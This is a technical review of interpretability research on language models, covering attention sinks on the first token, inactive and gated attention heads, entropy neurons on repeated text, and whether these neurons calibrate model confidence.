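*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that deep models need so many idle heads to limit how much information attention mixes between tokens. Every attention layer does some mixing, and too much makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. One token influences another through paths across the layers, and the weight of a path depends on the product of its attention weights. A path with a weight of 0.5 in each of three layers has a total weight of 0.125. With weights of 0.05, the total is 0.000125.

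To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread to other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed BOS. Removing a token the model normally uses may also disrupt it in other ways, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that sinks exist to limit mixing. But the theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts, and they report finding both. In Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to BOS.

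They also examined a head in Gemma 7B's first layer that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. Its value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for BOS. No neuron comes before this head, so the model can switch a head on and off without a deactivation neuron.

Guo and colleagues explain how training could produce this arrangement. They trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task with a vocabulary of 64 characters. Three common characters served as triggers, and the character after a trigger repeated the character before the trigger. After any other character, the next one depended only on the current character. The head learned to attend to the preceding character when the current character was a trigger, and to BOS otherwise.

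The analysis identifies two changes that reinforce each other. When the BOS token's value vector is small, attending to BOS does little harm, so training raises the attention scores for BOS. Once BOS receives most of the attention, training shrinks its value vector further. Replacing the softmax with ReLU, which doesn't force attention weights to sum to one, prevented the attention sink from forming, and the model still learned the task. Checkpoints of OLMo 7B showed similar changes. In layer 24, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1, and their value vectors later became much shorter than those of other tokens.

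Guo and colleagues' training analysis explains why BOS becomes a good place for unused attention, while deactivation neurons could determine when a particular head puts its attention there. The two accounts therefore largely address different questions, although Guo and colleagues present theirs as an alternative to deactivation neurons.

One of their results raises doubts about how much such neurons matter in newer models. They appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to a short text about summer and winter and measured the scores in layer 24 of OLMo. The scores for the first token varied much less than those for most other tokens. If the BOS score hardly changes, a head must switch on mainly because a content score rises above it. In our example, with the BOS score at 4, raising the first content score from 1 to 8 would give that token 98% of the attention. But the experiment used a single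 text, and these heads may stay dormant on most of the random tokens. The BOS score could vary more on tokens that activate the heads.

In a different proposal, BOS contributes to the prediction. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies small transformers whose induction heads estimate the next token from what followed similar contexts earlier in the text. In one construction, BOS supplies pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that keep an estimate from relying too heavily on a few real ones.

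Suppose a head finds three matching contexts, two followed by A and one by B, in a vocabulary of four tokens. Without BOS, the head's estimate is 67% for A and 33% for B. If BOS counts as one more observation, spread evenly over the vocabulary, the estimate is 56% for A, 31% for B and 6% for each of the other two tokens. If a neuron then triples the weight of BOS relative to the matches, A falls to 46% and the other two tokens rise to 12.5% each, so the neuron would be making the head's prediction less confident rather than switching the head off.

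To tell the two roles apart, a researcher could set the BOS value vector to zero without changing the attention weights. If BOS only absorbs unused attention, the predictions should hardly change, but if it supplies pseudo-counts, the predictions should become more extreme when the head has found only a few matches. BOS could play different roles for different heads in the same model.

Models that process images and text also provide some evidence. When *BOS Summary* (2026) changed the BOS representation to carry information about the current prompt, attention to BOS fell in every setting tested, and more attention went to the prompt. This fits the idea that heads use BOS because it is uninformative. But the method also changes the BOS key, which could lower the attention scores by itself.

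### Heads that are inactive without attending to BOS

A head can also write very little while attending to other tokens if those tokens have small value vectors. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures for identifying inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a given measure classed as inactive and checked the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

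When heads were chosen using the best measure for each model, about 12% on average could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. When they were chosen by their attention to the first token, fewer than 5% could be. The most reliable measure overall was the norm of a head's output relative to those of the other heads in its layer. The difference was largest in OLMo 2. In its 7B instruction-tuned version, 19.5% of heads could be zeroed using output norm, but only 1.5% using attention to the first token.

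The attention measure also depended heavily on the benchmark. To class 15% of that model's heads as inactive, the threshold had to be 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA. A head that gives less than a tenth of its attention to the first token clearly isn't using that token as an off state. The thresholds for output norm stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three benchmarks.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating heads with very high average attention to BOS consistently has little effect, particularly in deeper layers. The results are compatible, because very high attention to BOS can be a good sign that a head is dispensable even though many other dispensable heads don't show it.

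A search based on the BOS key could therefore miss many neurons that switch heads off. For example, a neuron could direct a head's attention to a full stop with a small value vector. Guo and colleagues saw the full stop act as a second sink in OLMo. Computing h with the keys of other common sink tokens would widen the search. Measuring the head's output norm, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would show whether the change in attention has switched the head off.

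### Models with explicit off switches

Some newer architectures let a head write nothing without attending to a sink. In gated attention, the model multiplies the head's output by a gate that it computes from the residual stream x. In a simple version with one gate per head, the output is

output = sigmoid(w_gate · x) × (weighted sum of the values)

If a neuron lowers w_gate · x from 2 to −2, the gate falls from 0.88 to 0.12 and the head's output shrinks by the same factor, but its attention weights don't change. A researcher could find such a neuron by computing w · w_gate and looking for strongly negative values, but not by using k_BOS or an attention map.

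Another option is to add a sink term to the softmax:

weight on token j = exp(z_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(z_i))

where z_j is the score for token j. The term exp(b) takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Cancedda mentions an early proposal by Evan Miller, the off-by-one softmax, which corresponds to b = 0. In later versions, b is a learned parameter.

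If b is a fixed number for each head, a neuron can't raise it the way neuron 4.3594 raises a BOS score, so it has to lower the scores of the real tokens instead. With b = 0 and scores of 1 and 0, the two tokens receive 79% of the attention. Lowering both scores by 4 leaves them with 6%, as in the BOS example. Finding these neurons would mean looking for output weights that lower the query's dot product with content keys in general. This is harder than using k_BOS, because content keys change with the text.

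Explicit switches don't always fully replace sink tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats attention to the first token, learned sink terms and explicit gates as different forms of the same gating. It notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still attract substantial attention despite the model's learned sink term. Models with gated attention may also still use some tokens as sinks. The paper suggests identifying these tokens as those that receive high attention and have small value vectors. In such a model, a researcher would have to search for both neurons that act on the switch and neurons that act on the remaining sinks.

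Gates seem to reduce the need for an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) cites earlier work by Qiu and colleagues showing that gated attention weakens sinks. In the paper's own experiments, sinks became stronger as the head dimension rose from 8 to 128, possibly because larger heads can separate the sink's key from other keys more cleanly. *What Layers When* (2025), which adds gates to the output of attention and MLP blocks, also argues that a gated model doesn't need to dilute attention through BOS.

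Further training can change how much even GPT-2 attends to BOS. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 to use sparser attention. The resulting model attended to BOS mainly in its first three layers and hardly at all from layer 5 onwards, whereas the original attended to it heavily throughout the later layers. A neuron that switched off a late head in the original by making it attend to BOS would have little effect by that route in the sparse model, even if the neuron's output weights hadn't changed.

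## Checking what the neurons do on natural and repeated text

Ablating an entropy neuron over a large sample of text measures its average effect, and fixing its activation at chosen values shows what effects it could have. To learn when the neuron is active in practice, and whether it helps at those moments, researchers have to track it token by token. They have done this mainly for entropy neurons, first on web text and then on repeated text, where these neurons become unusually active.

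### Hedging on web text

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on web text from C4 and studied one of the model's strongest entropy neurons, 11.2378. They applied clipped mean ablation to the neuron and compared the change in loss on each token with the original loss. The ablation slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model had predicted correctly and raised it on tokens where the model had confidently predicted something else.

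After the token "Mes" in one passage, GPT-2 Small confidently predicted "otherapy", as in "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active at "Mes" and limited the rise in loss. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging, because the neuron raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it by more when the model is confidently wrong.

The same pattern held for neuron 31.3228, the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 7B. Clipping it lowered the entropy considerably, lowered the loss on correct predictions and raised the loss on incorrect ones. LLaMA 2 has gated neurons, so 31.3228 can also have large negative activations, which could enlarge the normalisation scale too. Clipping leaves these values in place, so it may miss part of what the neuron does.

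Clipping any neuron that enlarges the scale would produce this pattern of gains and losses, so the pattern alone isn't strong evidence of hedging. The timing of the neuron's activity is more informative, because a useful hedge should be stronger where confident predictions often fail than where the same confidence is justified. The "Mes" example fits this, but it is a single example chosen as an illustration. A fuller test would group tokens by how confident the model is with the neuron clipped, then check whether the unclipped neuron is more active before errors than before correct predictions in the same group.

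### Repeated text

Repeated text suits such a study because induction heads can copy from the earlier passage, which makes models very confident. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100-token extracts from C4 to make 200-token sequences. They report using 100 sequences in the main text but 500 in the appendix.

As expected, GPT-2 Small's average loss and entropy dropped sharply in the second copy. The average activations of four of the six entropy neurons (11.584, 11.2378, 11.2123 and 11.2910) also changed substantially. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA 2 7B, entropy neurons were among the final-layer neurons whose activations changed most.

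The researchers then clipped each neuron's activation in the second copy to its mean in the first copy. Clipping 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less confident on repeated text. In Pythia 410M, token frequency neuron 23.417 instead makes the model more confident on repeated text.

The entropy was already low before it fell by 70%, and a modest change in the LayerNorm scale can have a large relative effect on a low entropy. Suppose the model gives the copied token a probability of 95% and spreads the other 5% evenly over the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary. The entropy is then 0.74. If clipping a neuron makes the scale 9% smaller, the copied token's probability rises to 98.7% and the entropy falls to 0.21, a drop of 71%. In practice the remaining probability is concentrated on fewer tokens, so the scale would have to change more to produce the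 same drop.

In the same example, the loss with the neuron active is 0.05 if the copied token is right and 13.8 if another token follows. Clipping the neuron changes these losses to 0.01 and 15.1. The neuron's hedge therefore lowers the average loss only if copying fails more than about 2.8% of the time.

The second half of each duplicated sequence is identical to the first, so copying never fails there and lower confidence can only raise the loss. The experiment shows that neuron 11.2378 counteracts the confidence that repetition produces, but testing whether this helps requires natural text, where a repeat can end at any token.

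Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so the extra activity of these two entropy neurons makes the model slightly more confident on repeated text, possibly because they partly cancel what 11.2378 writes into the null space, as anti-entropy neurons do. Clipping all the entropy neurons together would show their net effect, which we can't find by adding up the separate results.

### Natural repeats and the neuron that responds to their beginning

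For a more realistic test, Stolfo and colleagues selected 1,000 C4 sequences in which a string of six different tokens occurs twice. They clipped each neuron's activation to its value on random text.

Neuron 11.2378 again had the largest effect, but clipping it lowered the entropy by at most 20%. Its activation also rose less than in the duplicated sequences. Most of the entropy neurons become more active as a repeat continues, so a repeat of six tokens may end before they reach the levels seen in a repeat of 100. The 70% figure thus comes from an extreme case, and 20% is a better guide to short repeats in ordinary writing.

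Neuron 11.2870, by contrast, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repeat. Clipping it lowered the entropy in both the artificial and natural sequences, so it normally makes the model less confident when a repeat seems to be starting.

Caution makes sense at the start of an apparent repeat. If a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith" and "Mr." appears again, the next word may be "Smith" or another name. Each further match makes a genuine repeat more likely. Suppose a recurring token starts a repeated passage 5% of the time, and otherwise the next token matches the earlier text 10% of the time. The probability of a genuine repeat is then 5% at first, 34% after one further match, 84% after two and 98% after three. A neuron that lowers confidence only for the first few tokens fits this pattern well.

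Neuron 11.2870 is active mainly near the start of a repeat, so it is prominent in six-token repeats, while neurons whose activity keeps building are more prominent in 100-token repeats. A researcher who tested only long repeats could easily underestimate 11.2870, because its effect would be averaged over many later tokens where it is nearly inactive.

### From induction heads to entropy neurons

Stolfo and colleagues used the BOS ablation described earlier to test whether induction heads cause the neurons' activity. They chose the three GPT-2 Small heads that most consistently attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. These were head 1 in layer 5 (L5H1), head 5 in layer 5 (L5H5) and head 9 in layer 6 (L6H9).

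Ablating L5H1 by forcing it to attend to BOS lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Doing the same to L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference. The activation fell further when all three heads were ablated together, almost to its level in the first copy of the text. Ablating control heads from the same layers had little effect.

L5H1 had a substantial effect on five of the six entropy neurons. It raised the activation of neuron 11.2870 on the first few tokens of the repeat and lowered it after that. Earlier work had found that L5H1 specialises in long repeats, so its output may indicate how long a repeat has lasted. That would explain how 11.2870 can respond to the beginning of a repeat and then become inactive.

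Stolfo and colleagues also replaced L5H1's output with its average over the second copies, to separate a general signal of repetition from information about the token to copy.

| Treatment of L5H1 during the repeat | Approximate activation of 11.2378 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Output replaced with its average during repeats | 8 |
| All attention forced to BOS | 4 |

The average output preserved about four fifths of the activation that BOS ablation removed, so most of L5H1's influence on the neuron seems to come from a general signal that text is repeating.

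This signal isn't enough to activate the neurons by itself. When the researchers put the heads' average repeat output into the first copy of the text, before any repetition, the entropy neurons' activations hardly changed. Stolfo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that later components may activate the neurons only when this signal occurs together with another, such as the output of heads that detect when the current token has appeared before.

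They looked for components that could pass the signal on. They replaced the first 100 tokens of each sequence with unrelated text, so that the second half no longer repeated anything. For every earlier component, they took the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, which gives the component's direct contribution to the neuron's input, and compared the results with and without repetition.

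Of the six neurons, only 11.2870 received strong direct contributions from induction heads. For the other five, head 8 in layer 11 (the neurons' own layer) and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 stood out.

The induction heads' direct contribution to these five neurons was often negative, and became more negative during a repeat, even though turning the heads off lowered the neurons' activations. For instance, a head might directly subtract 1 from a neuron's input but cause intermediate components to add 6, for a net contribution of 5. Looking only at direct contributions would wrongly suggest that the head suppresses the neuron. To confirm the indirect route, a researcher would need to ablate the intermediate components during a repeat and check whether L5H1 loses its influence.

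Repeated text makes the model confident, so 11.2378 could instead be responding to confidence in general. The result with the average output counts somewhat against this, but the other induction heads could still have supplied the token to copy, leaving the model fairly confident. Measuring the neuron on text that is predictable without being repeated, such as the alphabet or a famous quotation, would help distinguish the two explanations.

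### Answers drawn from a supplied passage

Exact repetition is a narrow form of copying. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. The answer may copy a name or phrase from a document without repeating the surrounding text. Kuleshova and colleagues tested whether induction heads also activate entropy neurons in this setting.

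They took the one-third of answers in which the induction heads were most active and ablated the five strongest induction heads. This lowered the median activity of the selected final-layer neurons in all three models tested, while ablating five random heads left it almost unchanged. The trend was similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they varied the number of ablated heads.

On correct answers to questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, ablating the induction heads raised both the loss and the entropy more than ablating random heads did. Induction heads therefore appear to increase the model's confidence by supplying the answer more than they reduce it by activating entropy neurons.

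Kuleshova and colleagues also report that most of the selected neurons were more active in answers where the induction heads were more active. This correlation is weaker evidence than the ablation, because they recorded each neuron's highest activation in the answer, and a longer answer has more chances to produce a high value. The ablation avoids this problem by comparing the same answer with and without the heads. But some of the selected neurons may not work through the normalisation scale.

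### Prompts that contradict what the model learned

If entropy neurons reduce confidence in copied text, they might also influence whether a model copies. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with the contradictory prompts described earlier. Each prompt states something false, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then repeats the sentence without its last word for the model to complete. The repeated wording encourages induction. For each fact, the researchers used the three false answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so that it was very unlikely to have learned them in training.

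The answer could come from the context ("Japanese"), from training ("English") or from neither. The model always chose its most likely token, without random sampling.

In Phi-1.5, mean-ablating 12 entropy neurons, about 0.15% of the final layer's neurons, moved 2.5% of the answers that had come from neither the context nor training to the context's answer. The average for the 100 random control sets was 0.3%. Only 0.4% of learned answers moved to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for the controls.

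The table gives the results for all five models, with control averages in brackets. The percentile is the share of random sets that changed fewer answers overall than the entropy neurons did.

| Model | Neither to context | Neither to learned | Learned to context | All answers changed | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 1.1% (0.2%) | 0.4% (0.2%) | 1.0% | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 3.1% (0.1%) | 0.5% (0.9%) | 0.5% | 99 |
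| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.0% (1.2%) | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.3%) | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 1.4% (0.4%) | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.5% | 91 |

Very few answers changed in any model. The published percentages imply that roughly one Phi-1.5 answer in six originally came from neither source, so the 2.5% amounts to about 0.4% of all prompts. In Llama-3-8B, such answers can't have made up much more than 6% of the prompts. Of these, 6.2% changed to the context answer, 3.1% changed to the learned answer and 90.6% didn't change. Those percentages match two, one and 29 prompts out of 32, although larger groups would also fit.

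The results also depend on the replacement value. Tighidet and colleagues repeated the test with each neuron's median activation, its mode, and the values three standard deviations above and below its mean. If either of those last two values fell outside the neuron's observed range, they used the nearest observed value. The next table gives the percentile for each choice.

| Model | Mean | Median | Mode | Low extreme | High extreme |
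|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-2 Small | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 84 | 60.5 | 87 | 99 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 92.5 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 91 | 92 | 87 | 99 | 84 |

Only Phi-1.5 and GPT-2 Small have consistently high percentiles. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons rank above 99% of random sets with mean replacement but above only 60.5% with mode replacement. Replacing activations with the high extreme changed 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers. Replacing them with the mode changed 93.8% of GPT-2 Small's, which is surprising because the mode is a neuron's most common activation. Changes this large probably reflect the intervention more than the neurons' normal role.

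### Do entropy neurons suppress copying?

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. On the project's web page, they cite the rise from 0.3% to 2.5% in Phi-1.5 as evidence that the neurons "prevent inappropriate context copying". In four of the five models, ablating the neurons moved more answers from neither source to the context than random ablations did, as we would expect if the neurons normally suppress copying.

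But the ablation also moved answers that had matched neither source to what the model had learned. Of the Phi-1.5 answers that left the "neither" group, 69% switched to the context's answer, compared with roughly 60% when random neurons were ablated. In Llama-3-8B, both shares were about 67%, though the control figures are rounded, so this comparison is imprecise. Ablating the entropy neurons caused many more switches than ablating random neurons, but those switches didn't clearly favour the context any more strongly.

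Moves from learned answers to the context's answer are a more direct test, because the two sources compete in those cases. If entropy neurons kept the context from overriding learned knowledge, ablating them should make these moves more common. In Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1.4B, the moves were rarer than under random ablation. They were somewhat more common in Phi-1.5 and clearly more common in Mistral 7B, but none of Mistral's answers moved from matching neither source to matching the context. Tighidet and colleagues' printed examples, such as Phi-1.5 changing "English" to "Japanese" for Kentucky, all show the less common switch from a learned answer to the context's.

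It is also unclear how a pure entropy neuron could change these answers. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, the final normalisation has no offset, so changing the scale doesn't change the top token. The changed answers in these models must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits. Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium one after another. Entropy changed proportionally much more than loss, and they concluded that the neurons have little influence on which token the model predicts. Counting changed answers therefore captures little of what these neurons do.

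GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5 do have an offset, so a change of scale can reverse a close ranking. Suppose the scale is 1.1, and the context contributes 11 to "the" and 15.4 to "Japanese" before division. If the offset then adds 3 to "the" and subtracts 1.2 from "Japanese", their logits are 13 and 12.8, so the model predicts "the". If ablation lowers the scale to 1, the logits become 14 and 14.2, and the prediction changes to "Japanese".

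In this example, the neuron suppresses the context's answer only because that answer is rarer than "the". It would suppress a rare learned answer in the same way, which could explain why ablation moved answers from neither source in both directions. Nobody seems to have tested this. A test would need to check whether the answers from neither source were mostly common words, and whether they still changed when the LayerNorm scale was frozen.

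In Phi-1.5 and GPT-2 Small, a few entropy neurons influence close decisions more than nearly all random sets of the same size, and removing them sometimes switches the model's output to the answer in the context. This supports a weaker claim than that the neurons suppress copying. For the other three models, the evidence is weaker or depends on the replacement value.

To test whether a neuron specifically suppresses copying, a researcher could record the logit of the context's answer minus the logit of the learned answer on every prompt, including those where the top answer doesn't change. Apart from the offset, a smaller scale increases the lead of whichever answer was already ahead. A neuron that suppresses copying should instead lower the context's answer relative to the learned one, regardless of which was ahead, and should do so much less when the prompt contains nothing to copy.

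## Judging whether these neurons calibrate the model

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is therefore a property of many predictions. An entropy neuron that limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong seems to improve calibration, but we can't tell from individual tokens whether it does.

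### Measuring calibration

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning. Researchers take the probability of the model's top answer as its confidence and sort the predictions into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

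ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 400 with 60% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a calibration curve, which falls below the diagonal wherever the model is overconfident.

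Entropy can't replace expected calibration error (ECE), because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. Loss does, but it also depends on how well the model distinguishes likely answers from unlikely ones. A model that guesses at random among four options with 25% confidence has an ECE of zero but a high loss.

The next table compares the three measures for a model that chooses between two answers and is right 70% of the time.

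| Confidence | ECE | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 94% | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 56% | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The gap between the two answers' logits is 2.94 at 95% confidence and 0.85 at 70%, so dividing the logits by about 3.5 removes the overconfidence. A larger LayerNorm scale can do this, but a single neuron would have to write a null-space vector more than three times as long as the rest of the residual stream. A 10% larger scale is more realistic, and it lowers the confidence only to 94%. This reduces the loss from 0.93 to 0.87 but hardly changes ECE, so a small test could easily miss one neuron's effect on ECE.

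As the last row shows, dividing the logits of an already calibrated model by 3.5 again makes it underconfident and raises its loss. A neuron that spread every prediction equally would therefore harm a calibrated model.

### When spreading the output helps

Shrinking all logits by a small fraction ε lowers the loss on a token by about ε × (loss − entropy), the same rule that explained why entropy neurons can rank high for rare tokens. Averaged over many tokens, the fall in loss is

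mean(ε) × mean(loss − entropy) + Cov(ε, loss − entropy)

Dividing all logits by the same fixed temperature on every token could produce the first term. The covariance is positive only if the neuron spreads the output more on tokens where the model is too confident, meaning that the loss exceeds the entropy. If average loss and average entropy are equal, as in the calibrated row of the table, only the covariance can make the neuron useful.

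ECE can miss this kind of benefit. Suppose a model is 80% confident everywhere but is right 70% of the time on legal text and 90% of the time on recipes, with equal amounts of each. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero. If a neuron lowers the confidence on legal text to 70%, the loss falls and the model becomes calibrated on legal text. But ECE rises to 0.05, because the underconfidence on recipes no longer cancels the overconfidence on legal text. Researchers should therefore report the loss too, and calculate ECE separately for different kinds of text.

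*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) suggests that such cancellation occurs in real models. The researchers mostly saw broad overconfidence when they averaged calibration errors over inputs with similar hidden states, but they found local variation in both directions when they used a learned grouping instead.

The right amount of spreading also depends on the model and the task. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the average ECE was 0.157 after fitting one temperature to all 14 combinations of model and task, 0.155 after fitting one per task, and 0.072 after fitting one per combination. These temperatures adjusted the models' stated confidence in their answers, so the numbers may not carry over to token probabilities.

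Selective corrections can work well. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect when Qwen3-4B-Instruct was likely to be wrong but confident about a mathematics problem, and rescaled the outputs of attention heads only in those cases. This lowered ECE from 21.9% to 9.2% and spoiled only 5.1% of the cases where the model had been right and confident. An entropy neuron would have to select the cases to correct through its own activation.

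### Why a calibrated model needs careful ablation

Training should make a base model fairly well calibrated on text like its training data. If shrinking all logits by 5% lowered the average loss, training could make that change by adjusting the final layer's weights. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a heuristic argument that training with cross-entropy loss also calibrates a model's answers to questions, provided that the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question. It predicts that reinforcement learning after pretraining, and reasoning step by step before answering, can break this calibration.

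A higher ECE after ablating a neuron doesn't show that the neuron has a special role in calibration. The model's other weights were trained alongside the neuron, so removing anything that affects the spread of the output is likely to worsen calibration. If the model is calibrated, removing a neuron that sharpens predictions would make it underconfident, and removing one that spreads them would make it overconfident.

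A researcher can test whether a neuron does more than a fixed temperature would by ablating it, then fitting a single temperature to the ablated model on separate text. If this restores the original calibration and loss, the temperature can replace the neuron's contribution. If the ablated model still does worse, the neuron's activation probably varies with the text in a useful way.

### Which studies measured calibration

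Stolfo and colleagues conclude that models have "dedicated circuitry to calibrate their confidence", but their evidence consists of changes in loss, entropy and distance from the unigram distribution. They acknowledge that entropy and this distance are rough proxies for confidence, and leave question answering to future work. The hedging pattern doesn't show whether these neurons calibrate the model, since any neuron that enlarges the scale would produce it.

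Other studies of these neurons didn't measure calibration either. Gurnee and colleagues measured the LayerNorm scale, entropy and loss, Baroni and colleagues measured loss and entropy, and Tighidet and colleagues counted changed answers. Nobody seems to have published calibration curves from before and after ablating entropy neurons or token frequency neurons.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) makes this comparison for other components. It identifies those that inflate the confidence a model states in words, and reports ECE before and after changing them. Replacing their activations with the mean reduced a Llama model's ECE by 96.9% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but by only 3.1% on MMLU, so a large improvement on one dataset may not carry over to another.

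*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) intervenes on attention heads and reports that this improves calibration on five multiple-choice benchmarks without reducing accuracy. It uses ECE, the loss on the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. Using all three makes it harder to mistake a peculiarity of ECE for an improvement. These results show that changing a few components can improve calibration, but they provide little evidence about final-layer neurons.

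### Confidence correction in the last layers

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) used the logit lens to measure Phi-2's accuracy and ECE at each layer as the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell towards the final layer, 31. So the model seemed to settle on its answers, become overconfident and then correct its confidence. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8B, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2 7B.

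Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) later found the same correction on a different task in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They asked instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake. On unaltered articles, ECE rose and then fell in the upper layers for all nine combinations of model and dataset. The final ECE ranged from 0.016 for LLaMA on one dataset to 0.289 for Qwen on a harder one, so the correction was often incomplete.

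Part of the pattern may come from the logit lens, because training fits the unembedding to the final layer's output, not to intermediate states. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) fitted a temperature to predictions read out at different depths. In models trained at a fixed depth, the best temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every earlier depth and about 1 at full depth. In models trained at varying depths, it stayed near 1 throughout. An intermediate prediction can therefore look overconfident even if no later component exists to correct its confidence. This may not fully explain the results for Phi-2, where ECE fell over several layers instead of in one step.

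*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied the Tuned Lens, a variant of the logit lens, to five models on 12 datasets. The probability of the final answer changed similarly across layers whether the model was certain or uncertain. This is some evidence against a correction that applies only to uncertain predictions, but not against one that applies to every prediction.

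Joshi and colleagues also tried to test the role of the effective null space. They rebuilt Phi-2's unembedding without the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of its singular values. Accuracy hardly changed, and ECE fluctuated slightly. They conclude that the null space plays a limited supporting role in calibration.

But this experiment leaves the entropy neurons' main mechanism intact. Removing the null-space directions from the unembedding doesn't change the residual stream, so a vector in the null space still increases the LayerNorm scale and shrinks every logit. Only the small direct effects of those directions are lost. Testing this mechanism would require removing the null-space part of the residual stream before the final LayerNorm calculates its scale, and then measuring ECE.

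Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction that controls confidence. They took the change in the residual stream at each of Phi-2's last three layers, scaled each change to length 1 and averaged them. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A vector calculated from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It did not work in Mistral or LLaMA 2.

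This calibration direction isn't confined to the null space, so Joshi and colleagues think it works differently from entropy neurons. But adding a long vector in almost any direction enlarges the LayerNorm scale, which lowers confidence and can improve the calibration of an overconfident model. Comparing the vector with random vectors of the same length, and repeating the test with the scale frozen, would show whether its direction matters.

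Final-layer neurons can't explain the whole correction in Phi-2, because ECE begins to fall before the last layer. They could contribute to the final step, and earlier neurons could also write into the null space. Ablating the entropy neurons and recalculating ECE for the last few layers would show how much of the correction depends on these neurons.

### Base models and post-trained models

Companies usually train a base model further to follow instructions, and the resulting models tend to be more overconfident. If entropy neurons control confidence, this post-training might change them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares the ten selected neurons in each base model with the ten in its post-trained version.

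| Base model | Compared with | Neurons in both sets of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct version | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct version | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Instruct version | 9 |

The shared neurons also had nearly the same output weights, judging by the ratio of their norm to the logarithm of their LogitVar. The average difference in this ratio was below 1% of its typical value in four of the pairs and about 2% in LLaMA 2. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

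That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the comparison covers only output weights, not activations. A neuron's activation depends on its input weights and on the earlier layers, all of which post-training can change. In GPT-2 Small, ablating a single induction head halved the activation of neuron 11.2378, and post-training could have a similar effect.

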